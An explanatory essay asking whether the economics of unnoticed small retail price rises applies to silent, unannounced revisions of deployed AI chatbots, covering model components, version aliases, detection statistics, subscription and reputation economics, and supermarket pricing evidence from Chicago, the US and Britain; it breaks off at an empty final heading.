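# Small unannounced changes to AI models in use: does the economics of unnoticed retail price changes apply?

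## What a silent revision is and why people might miss one

A silent revision is a change to a deployed AI system's behavior that the developer doesn't tell users about at the time. The company might retrain the model behind a chatbot, or reword the hidden instructions at the top of every conversation, without changing the name users see. Economists have found a similar pattern in supermarkets, which raise prices by a few cents more often than they cut them by a few cents. One explanation is that shoppers sensibly ignore changes that small. The same logic would apply to AI systems only if users miss or ignore small revisions and developers gain when they do.

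*Asymmetric price adjustment in the small* (Chen, Levy and colleagues, 2008) quotes a June 2001 Associated Press story about General Mills raising its cereal prices by an average of 2 percent. That added six or seven cents to a box that cost around three dollars in the Minneapolis area, and one local shopper, John French, doubted he would even notice. A chatbot user might similarly miss an unannounced change that makes answers slightly shorter for the same monthly fee. No one prefers to pay more for the same cereal, but a slightly different chatbot at the same price may not be a loss. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced an update that trimmed unneeded detail from answers. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the tighter style as an improvement, and some users surely agree.

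### The parts that can change

A chatbot consists of a model and many supporting components, and the developer can change nearly all of them without changing the name.

| Part | What it is | What a change does to the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Can shift content, tone and ability on any subject, including subjects the retraining did not target |
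| System prompt | Text the developer places ahead of the user's first message | Shifts tone, length and what the model will discuss |
| Routing | The provider's automatic choice of which model or setting answers a request | Hands some questions to a stronger or weaker model |
| Reasoning effort | How much working the model does before it answers | Less effort means faster replies and, on hard questions, more mistakes |
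| Safety filters | Smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies | Turn some answers into refusals, or pass the request to another model |
| Compression | Storing the weights with fewer digits, or deleting some of them, to save computing | Leaves most answers similar and may cost some accuracy |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model on the provider's chips | Alters speed, sometimes wording, and quality if there is a bug |

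Developers have published examples of most of these. The examples show what a company can change under a fixed name, though changes announced the same day are not silent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a new system prompt in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line once added to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. Routing and safety filters often work together. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that check for suspicious hacking activity and send high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a filter sends flagged biology questions to a different model, Opus 5. Compression is harder to document. *Log Probability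 Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that providers might quietly compress models to save money, but doesn't name one that did.

The closest real match to the imaginary Tuesday is a series of changes to reasoning effort. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking, on the grounds that users preferred faster responses. The same update lowered the Extended setting by mistake. On Tuesday, February 3, the company made "another small reduction" to Standard, and a day later it restored Extended. People who had picked Extended therefore got less thinking than they had asked for during those 25 days. The entry listing all these changes is dated February 4. Unless OpenAI announced the January change earlier and later folded that announcement into the entry, the change was a silent revision in the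 strict sense, and OpenAI had not intended the cut to Extended.

### Names that stay put and names that move

Many businesses reach these models through an API, a programming interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Their programmers choose a model by entering either a snapshot's name or an alias. A snapshot is a model version, traditionally with a date in its name, that the model's developer says will stay the same. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the purpose of snapshots as keeping "performance and behavior" consistent. An alias is a name that the developer can point to a newer version at any time.

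OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on January 13, 2026, the company pointed the alias `gpt-realtime-mini`, which names a voice model, to a snapshot from December 2025. It told anyone who wanted the older model to specify the October snapshot. A business whose software used the alias got the new model without changing its code. Some aliases are meant to change this way. `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes aliases that switch automatically to each new stable version of its Gemini models.

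A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two. A snapshot also fixes less than users might assume. Anthropic promises not to change the weights and configuration behind a snapshot's name, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. Pinning a version therefore rules out the kind of change in the first row of the table, but several of the others remain possible.

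Outside testers mostly work with endpoints. Researchers use the word to mean one model served by one provider through an API, while OpenAI's documentation uses it for the separate addresses that handle chat, images and so on. The provider matters because anyone may download and serve an open-weight model. If two companies offer the same model, they run separate endpoints, and one might compress the model while the other does not.

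### Who is in a position to see a change

On one Tuesday in February, OpenAI slightly reduced Standard thinking time for ChatGPT subscribers, and GPT-5.2 became about 40 percent faster for API customers. OpenAI attributed the speedup to better serving software and said the weights had not changed. It lists the two changes in separate logs, one for ChatGPT users and one for API customers.

Someone using a chat app sees a product name and their own conversations, but the name may cover several models. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October 2026, paying subscribers on the Plus plan got a model called GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. One model name can also cover two versions. The August update to GPT-5.6 Sol changed the version in ordinary chats but not the one in OpenAI's Work and Codex products. A user who read the release notes would still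 not know everything about the system they were using. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt for its current models, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish.

Developers who build on an API have more control. They write their own system prompt, can often set the reasoning effort, and can save a set of test questions to rerun whenever they suspect the model has changed. OpenAI sometimes asks developers to rerun their tests. In September 2026, it fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two models released three days earlier, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

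Outside testers, who are researchers or auditors with no access to the company's records, send the same prompt to an endpoint repeatedly and compare the responses. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These carry far more information than the text alone, but GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not return them. Even a tester who detects a change can rarely tell which part of the system changed, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to. Anthropic notes that updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to the API, so a tester who watches only the API would miss them.

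### Three things "unnoticed" can mean

Rational inattention means ignoring information because noticing and using it would take more time and effort than it is worth. A household that buys one box of cereal a week loses about three dollars a year to a six-cent rise. To catch the rise, someone has to remember last week's price, compare it with the new one and think about switching brands, and do the same for everything else in the cart. Most people would rather lose the three dollars than spend that time. A shopper may therefore know that prices creep up and still be right not to watch them. The attention threshold is the size of change below which buyers or users do not react, and it is the basis of the next section's formal argument about when a firm profits.

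John French told the Associated Press that he doubted he would notice the higher price, and also that a few cents was "no big deal". The first remark is about perception and the second is about whether to act. Chen and colleagues support their explanation by citing research on both the "just noticeable difference" (the smallest change a person can detect) and "price indifference bands" (ranges within which a price change does not affect buying). The distinction hardly matters for groceries, since the shopper buys the cereal whether he misses the increase or doesn't mind it.

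For a chatbot it matters a good deal, because there is another possibility. A user may fail to perceive that answers have become shorter. A user may perceive it and not bother to do anything. Or a user may react without knowing the cause: they ask more follow-up questions, drift to a competitor, or decide that the chatbot was never much good. Something like this happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Users complained that the tool had become worse, and Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell apart from the normal run of feedback before it traced them to three separate changes. (One of those changes was not silent, since a message in the product had explained it.)

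The retail argument depends on customers behaving as they did before the change. Users who do not perceive a revision, or do not care about it, meet that condition, but others might leave without knowing why and still truthfully say in a survey that they had noticed no change. Showing that a revision cost the developer nothing therefore requires evidence about behavior, such as the cancellation rate (the share of subscribers who leave in a month), and not just evidence that people cannot identify the revision.

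### Why a change is hard to spot in a chatbot

A price tag gives the same number to everyone who looks at it that day. A chatbot can answer the same question differently twice in a minute, and most of this variation is deliberate. At each step the model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software then draws a token at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

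where $T$, the temperature, controls how adventurous the draw is. If only two tokens are in play and their scores differ by 1, the favorite wins about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 88 percent at 0.5. Once a different token comes up, everything after it can go another way. There is unintended variation too. The scores themselves wobble slightly, as Chauvin and colleagues explain, because the provider processes each request in a batch with other people's and may send successive requests to different chips.

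Suppose a chatbot's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, and a revision cuts the average by 5 percent, to 190. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the cut at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (80/10)^2$, or roughly 1,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. A shopper who remembers last week's price needs only one look at the shelf. Inattention therefore doesn't explain everything users miss, since someone who studied every reply carefully for a week could still be unable to tell that the answers had become shorter.

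Comparing answers over time is even harder in ordinary use. People rarely ask the same thing twice, so a short answer on Wednesday may only reflect a simpler question. The app may store old conversations, but an old answer is a useful benchmark only if someone asks the same question again under the same conditions. If the app stores facts about its user, the second answer may also draw on new information. A developer can avoid most of these problems with a fixed test suite, which is an unchanging set of prompts with a scoring rule, and by keeping the old scores. Answers will still vary randomly, but repeated runs average this out, though they require more computing. For one person with a monthly subscription, building such a suite to find out whether answers have become ten words shorter would hardly be worth the effort.

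## The theory: when an unnoticed change pays the firm

If shoppers ignore price changes of a few cents, sales hardly respond within a band around the current price. A store therefore gains revenue by raising a price a few cents and loses revenue by cutting it a few cents, because sales barely change either way. Chen and colleagues use this to explain asymmetric pricing in the small, the pattern in which small price rises outnumber small cuts while large changes show no such imbalance. The edge of the band is the attention threshold. Shoppers react to both rises and cuts beyond it, so the store no longer has a reason to prefer one to the other.

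Suppose a store buys boxes for $2.20 each and sells 100 a week at $2.50, about the average supermarket price Chen and colleagues give. The cost and the number sold are invented.

| Price | Sales, attentive shoppers | Profit | Sales, inattentive shoppers | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.40 | 141 | $28 | 100 | $20 |
| $2.50 | 100 | $30 | 100 | $30 |
| $2.60 | 72 | $29 | 100 | $40 |

The attentive column assumes a price elasticity of about 8.3, meaning that sales fall by roughly 8.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. At that elasticity $2.50 is the most profitable price, and the store loses a dollar or two if it raises or lowers the price by 10 cents. If shoppers don't notice the change, the store gains $10 from the same rise and loses $10 from the same cut.

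Chen and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis after finding that existing theories predicted something else. Limited storage space might make a store reluctant to cut prices, but it would matter most for large cuts, which bring in the most extra business. Customers' anger at price rises would produce more cuts than rises. Inflation explains part of the imbalance, but some of it remained in months when producer prices were flat or falling. Their theory allows for small cuts. A store may match a competitor's price, clear food that is about to expire, or follow a simple rule such as taking 2 percent off a whole category.

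### How wide the band is

The 2008 article describes the band only in words, but Chen and colleagues had worked out a model of it in a 2004 working paper. A shopper divides a budget between good A and everything else, B, and gets utility $v \ln A + \ln B$, where $v$ sets how much of the budget goes to A. The price of A is then multiplied by $\tau$. The shopper can work out a new shopping plan, at a cost of $x$ in utility, or keep buying the same amount of A and spend whatever is left on B. Keeping the old plan loses

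$$L(\tau) = -\ln\left[\tau^{v}(1 + v - v\tau)\right]$$

compared with the best new plan. This loss is zero when the price hasn't changed and grows in both directions. The shopper stays inattentive as long as $L(\tau)$ is less than $x$. When $v = 1$ the limits are $\tau = 1 \pm \sqrt{1 - e^{-x}}$, so a cost of $x = 0.01$ produces a band of about 10 percent either way.

That is a wide band for a small cost, since 0.01 in utility is worth only about half a percent of the shopper's budget. The reason is that $L$ grows with roughly the square of the price change. A price rise certainly hurts the shopper, but paying attention doesn't reverse it. Attention only allows the shopper to rearrange purchases, which recovers very little. Suppose a household spends $2 of a $200 grocery budget on cereal and the price goes up 10 percent. The same cereal now costs 20 cents more, and by this formula the perfect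 adjustment would win back about one cent. (A nearly identical brand on the next shelf would make attention worth more, but the model doesn't include one.)

Repeat purchases narrow the band, because a shopper who re-plans once benefits on every later purchase. In the working paper's longer version, the limit comes from $nL(\tau) = x$, where $n$ is the number of purchases still to come at the new price. With the same $x$, the band shrinks from 10 percent for one purchase to 5 percent for four and 2 percent for 25. People often keep subscriptions for years, and a subscriber who expects to stay for 25 months has more reason to look into a small change than someone buying a single box of cereal.

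Buyers may also expect the rise. In the two-period model, they know that the store will raise the price to the top of the band, and they plan their purchases accordingly, so the store starts lower. With a 10 percent band, the first price is about 4.8 percent below what an attentive shopper would face, and the second is about 4.8 percent above it. The shopper buys the same quantity as an attentive one would and pays the same on average. Small rises still happen, but the store earns nothing extra from them. A seller therefore profits from inattention only if customers haven't allowed for it in advance. A chatbot developer would similarly gain little from quiet cuts in quality if everyone who signed up expected the answers to get slightly worse and would only subscribe at a lower fee.

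### Where the small rises stop

A store can't keep raising prices this way indefinitely. Chen and colleagues suggest that a shopper may rely on the price at which they last thought the purchase through. If so, the band stays centered on that price even as the store raises its own. Suppose the band reaches 25 cents above $2.50. The store can go to $2.60 and then to $2.70, where it makes a profit of $50 on 100 boxes. A third 10-cent rise takes the price to $2.80, and the shopper now reacts to the whole 30 cents at once. At the elasticity in the table, sales drop to 39 boxes and profit to about $23.

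It's unclear how well this limit carries over to a chatbot. A shopper can remember a price, but a chatbot user has only an impression of how good the answers were when they signed up, and that impression may drift along with the answers. A long series of small cuts in quality might therefore go further than a series of small price rises. Competition makes the cuts easier to notice, because someone who tries a rival product compares the two directly and sees the accumulated decline, however gradual it was. A prominent release by a competitor could prompt many users to make that comparison in the same week.

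The idea of a sharp threshold is open to question, because economists have modeled inattention in several ways. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumes that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, a concept from Claude Shannon's information theory. Someone with that limit sees prices imprecisely, rather than ignoring small changes and seeing large ones perfectly. Reis (2004), in *Inattentive Consumers*, assumes that gathering information and making a plan takes effort each time, so people do it only occasionally and follow the old plan in between. Even a very small effort can keep someone inattentive for a long time, since an outdated plan is usually close to the best one. In his model, people still notice extraordinary events, such as losing a job, immediately. Reis regards the two approaches as complementary, and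 says they "differ more in focus than in substance".

Reis's version seems the closest fit to a subscription that renews automatically. A subscriber who reviews their subscriptions every January may miss a fairly large change made in February but catch a small one made in December. In that case, the time until the next review protects the developer more than the size of the change does.

Another model, in *Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities* (2026), has no threshold. Buyers respond to part of every price change and otherwise act as if a default price still applied. The market then behaves just like one with fully attentive buyers and a lower elasticity. If the shoppers in the table responded to half of each price change, their elasticity would fall from 8.3 to about 4.2, and the store's most profitable price would rise from $2.50 to about $2.89. At that price, the store would gain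 nothing from further small rises. Partial attention can therefore explain high prices, but not why small rises outnumber small cuts. For a developer, it would mean that every cut in quality, however small, loses some subscribers.

### The same calculation for a subscription

Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and the developer spends $12 a month serving the average subscriber, leaving a margin of $8. If 4 percent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and is worth 25 × $8, or $200. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores interest and the cost of finding new customers. If the developer then shortens answers by 5 percent and the cost of serving subscribers falls in proportion, it saves 60 cents per subscriber per month.

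| Revision | Monthly margin | Value if cancellation stays at 4% | Cancellation rate that keeps the value at $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $8.00 | $200 | 4.0% |
| Saves $0.60 | $8.60 | $215 | 4.3% |
| Costs $0.60 | $7.40 | $185 | 3.7% |

If nobody's behavior changes, the saving is profitable and the improvement loses money, as in the supermarket. But the saving is profitable only while the monthly cancellation rate stays below 4.3 percent. With a million subscribers, the developer saves $600,000 a month, and 3,000 extra cancellations a month at $200 each would offset that. In general, a revision is profitable if it raises the margin by a larger percentage than it raises the cancellation rate. Here the margin rises by 7.5 percent, so the cancellation rate can rise by at most 7.5 percent, to 4.3 percent.

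Extra questions, like cancellations, could use up the saving. If shorter answers lead subscribers to ask one more question for every nineteen they used to ask, serving cost returns to $12. This can happen even if subscribers are happy and don't notice the change.

The comparison with groceries is weakest here, because an unnoticed price rise costs the shopper a few cents but leaves the cereal unchanged, while an unnoticed cut in quality makes the product itself worse. A student whose chatbot now makes slightly more mistakes in chemistry may get lower marks, find the chatbot less useful and cancel, without ever suspecting a revision. The price argument works because shoppers respond to the price they perceive, but people can respond to worse answers without noticing a change, because they get less out of them. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025), which deals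 with digital subscriptions, also distinguishes earlier work on inattention to price from work on inattention to quality.

If users respond this way, improvements can be profitable too. A revision that costs 60 cents more per month is worthwhile if it brings cancellation below 3.7 percent, whether or not anyone can say what got better. The firm therefore prefers small cuts only if cancellation stays flat when quality changes a little.

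The developer can find out whether it does much more easily than anyone else. It would need about 69,000 subscribers who got the revision and as many who didn't to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between monthly cancellation rates of 4.3 and 4.0 percent. A company with millions of subscribers can run that experiment before deciding, but an outsider can't, and a small developer might have to guess.

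### When longer answers earn more

API customers often pay by the token, which reverses part of the incentive. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens and spends $6 to produce them. A 500-token answer earns a fifth of a cent. If the provider makes answers 5 percent longer and customers send as many requests as before, it earns 5 percent more. The same revision would lose money on a flat subscription. Reasoning effort works similarly where the provider bills for the tokens a model uses while working toward an answer: more reasoning brings in more revenue from API customers and costs more to provide to subscribers. (Customers who pay by the token also receive a bill, and usage limits can put a kind of price on subscriptions, so not every revision escapes a price tag.)

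Developers have a reason to compress a model under both arrangements, because compression lowers the cost of each token. Cutting serving cost by 5 percent raises the margin by 7.5 percent in both invented examples. But a company that sells one model both ways has opposite incentives on answer length, since shorter answers might save it money in an app and reduce its revenue through the API. Anyone looking for a pattern in silent revisions therefore needs to separate the two cases.

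Businesses that buy through an API may notice more than individual subscribers do, but they don't always act on what they notice. *Asymmetric Wholesale Pricing* (Bergen, Levy and two co-authors, 2006) applies the pricing argument to manufacturers who sell to retailers. Retailers that find it costly to change their own prices leave them alone when the wholesale price moves slightly. A small wholesale rise therefore doesn't reduce the manufacturer's sales, which makes it profitable. A company that has built its software around one model is in a similar position. Rewriting prompts or moving to another provider takes engineers' time, so the company might detect a small decline in the model's performance in its own tests and reasonably put up with it.

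Many revisions don't save or earn money in any obvious way. A store that changes a price always charges more or less for the same box, but a developer who makes a chatbot friendlier, or stricter about medical questions, may be trying to please users or avoid legal trouble. The retail theory makes no prediction about such changes. Some cost money indirectly. If a friendlier tone led people to use the chatbot 5 percent more, each subscriber would cost an extra 60 cents a month to serve, and the revision would pay only if it brought cancellations below 3.7 percent.

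### What a reputation is worth

An older line of economics reaches a more favorable conclusion about sellers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler consider buyers who can judge quality only after they have paid, so a seller could take their money and deliver something cheaper. The seller does not cheat if honest sales earn a margin above cost, because cheating brings a single gain and forfeits all later margins. Buyers in the model also share what they learn, so a seller who cheats one customer loses the rest.

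Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) derives the price that keeps a seller honest:

$$p(q) = c(q) + r\,[c(q) - c(q_0)]$$

Here $c(q)$ is the cost of providing quality $q$, $q_0$ is the lowest quality on sale, and $r$ is the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover a deception. The longer buyers take, the larger the premium they must pay for a seller to have something to lose. Suppose good service costs $12 a month to provide, the worst costs $4, and interest is 1 percent a month. A premium of 8 cents is enough if buyers discover a cut within a month, but it has to be about a dollar if they take a year.

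The $8 margin in the subscription example is far more than either amount, so a developer in that position would have good reason to avoid a drastic cut that users would soon discover. The same reasoning doesn't extend to small cuts, because both models rely on buyers eventually discovering the truth. A user who can't distinguish 190-word answers from 200-word answers won't discover the cut, and so won't punish the developer for it.

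Reputation can still matter if a few people discover the cut and tell everyone else. In the subscription example, the developer breaks even if it loses an extra 0.3 percent of subscribers a month. If exposure would drive away a tenth of them, a 3 percent monthly chance of exposure would cause that loss on average. That is roughly one scandal every three years, and a developer who expected them more often would do better to leave the answers unchanged. Reputation may protect grocery shoppers less. The Associated Press did report General Mills's rise of six or seven cents a box, but the shopper it quoted was not bothered. An outside tester who showed that a famous chatbot had quietly become worse might well provoke a stronger reaction.

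Snapshots look like an application of the same idea. A developer that promises not to change a named version gives customers a standard to hold it to, and breaking that promise would be more embarrassing than a vague decline in an app. This suggests that unannounced cuts are least likely in snapshots and more likely in products without that promise.

### What the theory predicts

If the retail argument applies to AI systems, then for products with a flat fee:

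- Small silent revisions that reduce quality and save money should outnumber small ones that improve quality at a cost. For API customers who pay by the token, the prediction about length reverses.
- Large changes should show no such imbalance, because users notice them in either direction.
- Developers should advertise improvements and say nothing about cuts. Chen and colleagues point out that stores put up signs for sales, presumably because shoppers would otherwise miss them.
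- A run of small cuts should stop once the total decline approaches the point at which users would reconsider the subscription.

The third prediction is the weakest test, since any company advertises its improvements, whether or not its customers are attentive. The first is more distinctive but harder to check fairly. Chen and colleagues had to allow for inflation, which produces extra price rises by itself. Similarly, as AI technology improves, developers can often provide better answers at lower cost, so small gains might outnumber small cuts even if developers were exploiting inattention. Accidents would add to the cuts, because a bug in a carefully tuned system is more likely to make it worse than better. OpenAI's unintended reduction of Extended thinking time, for example, would count as a cut.

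Ling, Ray and Levy (2025), in *Retail Price Ripples*, found cases in which small price cuts outnumbered small rises, which the simple theory doesn't predict. They suggest that a store could use many small cuts to obscure a large rise. A developer might similarly make many minor improvements to a model around one substantial reduction in quality, and simply counting the changes would then make its record look generous.

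A better test would compare periods or groups in which attention differs. Levy, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Price Adjustment over the Business Cycle*, did this for groceries, reasoning that people have more time and more reason to compare prices when unemployment is high. On average, the imbalance between small price increases and decreases extended to changes of 10.3 cents in the eight months of lowest unemployment, but only 0.6 cents during a recession. The data covered only one recession, so something else about those months could have contributed. For chatbots, the equivalent result would be fewer small cuts in quality when a rival's release prompts users to compare products, and fewer in services whose customers run their own tests.

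## Store price records: small rises outnumber small cuts

Chen and colleagues found the pattern in the records of a single supermarket chain, Dominick's, which had 94 stores in the Chicago area and about a quarter of the local market. They obtained 98.7 million of its weekly prices, covering 18,037 products from September 1989 to May 1997. They excluded beer and cigarettes, which governments regulate heavily, and compared price rises with price cuts in the other 27 categories.

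At one store, for example, the price of frozen orange juice rose by five cents or less 24 times over 400 weeks and fell by five cents or less 11 times. Seven of the rises and one of the cuts were exactly two cents.

For each category, Chen and colleagues counted the rises and cuts of every size from one cent upward, and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. If a category had $R$ rises and $C$ cuts of, say, three cents, the usual test statistic is

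$$z = \frac{R - C}{\sqrt{R + C}}$$

A value of 1.96 or more would be rare if rises and cuts were equally likely. The asymmetry threshold is the last size at which rises outnumber cuts by that margin. With 10,000 three-cent changes, 5,098 rises would be just enough. (The asymmetry threshold describes what stores do, while the attention threshold describes what shoppers ignore. If the theory is right, the two should roughly coincide.)

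The average asymmetry threshold was 11.3 cents, a little under 5 percent of a typical price. It ranged from zero for shampoo to 30 cents for painkillers. The shampoo result fits the theory poorly. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey that buyers of health and beauty products have a price indifference band of 17 percent, or about 50 cents on a $2.95 bottle. Dominick's could apparently have raised shampoo prices by small amounts without buyers noticing, yet small rises did not outnumber small cuts.

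The test also treats every price change as a separate decision. Dominick's set prices for the whole chain, with some variation between stores, so one manager's decision to add two cents could appear in the data dozens of times. The z values therefore understate the uncertainty.

The Dominick's data contain about 10.3 million price rises and 9.4 million cuts. Changes of five cents or less made up 17.09 percent of the rises and 14.00 percent of the cuts, or about 1.76 million small rises and 1.32 million small cuts. Small rises were 33 percent more common than small cuts. Some surplus is unsurprising because rises were more common overall, but among changes of more than five cents, rises outnumbered cuts by only 5 percent. Cuts still made up 43 percent of the small changes.

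### How much of it is inflation

When costs are rising, stores raise prices more often than they cut them, even if shoppers notice every change. Chen and colleagues therefore recalculated the thresholds for months with little or no inflation. The average fell to 8.2 cents in months when producer prices rose by no more than 0.1 percent, and to 6.2 cents in months when they were flat or falling. They conclude that inflation accounts for about half of the asymmetry. It may account for nearly all of it for some products. The threshold for cereal, for example, dropped from 29 cents to one cent in the months without inflation.

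Two other results suggest that inflation does not fully explain the asymmetry. US inflation slowed over the period, but the average threshold rose from 0.6 cents in the first twelve months to 9.0 cents in the last twelve. The asymmetry also appeared in 23 of the 27 categories when Chen and colleagues looked only at products whose prices were no higher at the end of the period than at the start. Such products can still have more small rises than small cuts, for example if a price rises ten times by a cent and then falls once by ten cents.

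In the yearly figures for 1990, however, small cuts outnumbered small rises in eight of the 21 categories with data.

### Newer records point both ways

Ling and colleagues repeated the analysis on almost 79 billion weekly prices from 2006 to 2015, covering 527 types of product at 161 American retailers. They found both the original pattern and its reverse, in which small cuts outnumber small rises. Ling's doctoral thesis on the same data, *An Investigation of Asymmetric Pricing “In the Small”* (2021), breaks down the results.

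| | Small rises outnumber small cuts | Small cuts outnumber small rises | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product types | 247 (average threshold 18.1 cents) | 164 (7.4 cents) | 116 |
| Retailers | 93 (21.4 cents) | 40 (9.5 cents) | 28 |

Small rises outnumber small cuts in fewer than half of the product types, though this pattern is more common than the reverse and extends to larger price changes. Most food departments show it, with small rises outnumbering small cuts for changes of up to 72 cents in packaged meat and 48 cents in fresh produce. Small cuts outnumber small rises in health and beauty products, household supplies and general merchandise. Some categories show opposite patterns in the two studies. At Dominick's, small rises in toothpaste prices outnumbered small cuts for changes of up to 18 cents, but in the newer data small cuts were more common for oral hygiene products.

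With this much data, a tiny imbalance can pass the statistical test. Ling counted 4.19 billion rises and 4.10 billion cuts of 17 cents or less, so 50.5 percent of these small changes were rises. The z value for that split is nearly 1,000. A threshold of 18 cents therefore shows the range of price changes over which rises outnumber cuts, but the store could be making small rises twice as often as small cuts or almost equally often.

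Inflation also looks more important here than it did at Dominick's. When Ling pooled all the products and calculated one threshold for each year, it was 21 cents or more in 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2011, the four years with the highest consumer price inflation, all above 2.8 percent. In the other six years the threshold was never above eight cents, and in five of them small cuts were in the majority. Ling compares the first and last years as a check on inflation and assumes that inflation rose between them, but the thesis's figures show it falling from 3.2 to 0.1 percent. That fall alone would produce the weaker pattern at the end. Inflation can't explain everything, though, since 218 product types still had more small rises than small cuts in the months when producer prices were flat or falling.

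### Many small cuts and a few large rises

Chakraborty, Dobson and colleagues (2015), in *Pricing in inflationary times*, had already found the reverse pattern in Britain. They followed the prices of 370 products at Tesco, Asda and Sainsbury's from late 2003 to 2010 and copied the tests that Chen and colleagues had used. Cuts outnumbered rises for changes up to about six pence, and a great many of the cuts were one penny. Rises were more common for changes of about ten pence or more. The share of changes that were cuts was highest in 2008, when food prices were rising fastest.

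Suppose a supermarket cuts eight prices by a penny each and raises two others by 15 pence each. It can truthfully advertise four times as many cuts as rises, while a customer who buys all ten products pays 22 pence more. Chakraborty and colleagues call this obfuscation, and they think British supermarkets used it to make rising grocery bills harder to see. Under Chen and colleagues' theory, a small cut is wasted because no one notices it, but here the cut is worth making because the store can advertise it.

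Several findings support this account. In 2006 and 2007, Asda ran three television advertisements that mentioned hundreds of price cuts. In the following two years, it ran 36. Penny cuts also tended to come when a chain's prices were rising faster than general inflation. Asda had above-average penny cuts and above-inflation price growth in the same week 22 percent of the time, compared with the 14 percent or so expected if the two were unrelated. Chakraborty and colleagues put the most weight on a test involving first digits. Shoppers are more likely to notice a rise that changes the first digit, such as 88p to 91p, than one that doesn't, such as 85p to 89p. All three chains made more price cuts in weeks when they made more rises that changed the first digit, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49.

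Ordinary competition could explain much of this. A store has no competitive reason to take a penny off a price that is already lower than its rivals', so Chakraborty and colleagues looked for such cuts. These made up about 13 percent of Asda's penny cuts, 4 percent of Tesco's and under 1 percent of Sainsbury's. The rest might have been attempts to match or undercut a rival. Chakraborty and colleagues take the chains' steady profit margins in 2008 and 2009 as evidence against a price war, but penny cuts would barely have reduced margins anyway.

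They suggest that their results differ from Chicago's because supermarkets can settle into either of two pricing habits. A chain that has to raise its prices overall can make the rises easier for shoppers to accept with a few large, noticeable cuts or with many small ones, and each approach may be stable as long as rivals do the same. Sainsbury's, which they consider the closest British equivalent to Dominick's, behaved more like Dominick's in the early years.

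### Are the small changes real?

Ling's data come from the market research firm Nielsen, which records a product's weekly price as the average across all units the store sold. Suppose the shelf price is $2.50 and a tenth of buyers use a 20-cent coupon one week. The recorded price falls to $2.48 that week and returns to $2.50 the next. The data therefore show a two-cent cut and a two-cent rise, although the shelf price never changed.

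Eichenbaum, Jaimovich and colleagues argue in *How Frequent Are Small Price Changes?* (2012) that measurement errors produce the "vast majority" of small changes. Ling reports their finding that calculating prices as averages raised the share of changes smaller than 1 percent from 1.7 to 8.4 percent in one set of supermarket records. Ling also discusses Campbell and Eden (2014), who blame both technical errors and averaging over the week.

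Ling replies that such errors should create as many false rises as false cuts, and so shouldn't make small rises outnumber small cuts. That holds for the coupon example above, but not if use of the coupon declines gradually. If 30 percent of buyers use it in the first week, 20 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and none after that, the average price falls once by six cents and then rises three times by two cents. A single coupon would then produce more small rises than small cuts, the pattern that the theory attributes to inattentive shoppers.

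Ling therefore also removed fractional prices, multi-packs and extreme changes, which made little difference. Of 56 broad product groups, 31 had more small rises than small cuts both before and after, and the number with more small cuts went from 22 to 23. Leaving out the roughly one billion one-cent changes mattered more. It raised the number of groups with more small rises from 31 to 37 and lowered the number with more small cuts from 22 to 17. Cookies went from having more small cuts, at one cent only, to having more small rises up to 30 cents. Ling stops counting at the first size where the imbalance disappears or changes direction, so a quirk in the one-cent changes can decide how a category is classified.

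The most direct test used receipts from two Italian stores, which record what each customer paid. Ling calculated the thresholds from daily prices and again from weekly averages of the same data. The average thresholds did not differ significantly, and Ling concludes that averaging can't be the whole explanation. But in one store, averaging created an 11-cent threshold for canned food where the daily prices had none. Only three of the 25 departments in the two stores showed any asymmetry before averaging, so the test provides little evidence about whether averaging inflates the asymmetry in 35,000 other stores.

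This objection applies much less to the British prices. Data collectors recorded them from the shelves, and each chain charged the same prices in its large stores nationwide, so there was nothing to average. Dominick's prices are more open to doubt because they come from cash registers and reflect coupons. The British record is therefore the cleanest of the large price records, and it has more small cuts than small rises.

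### Other reasons for small rises

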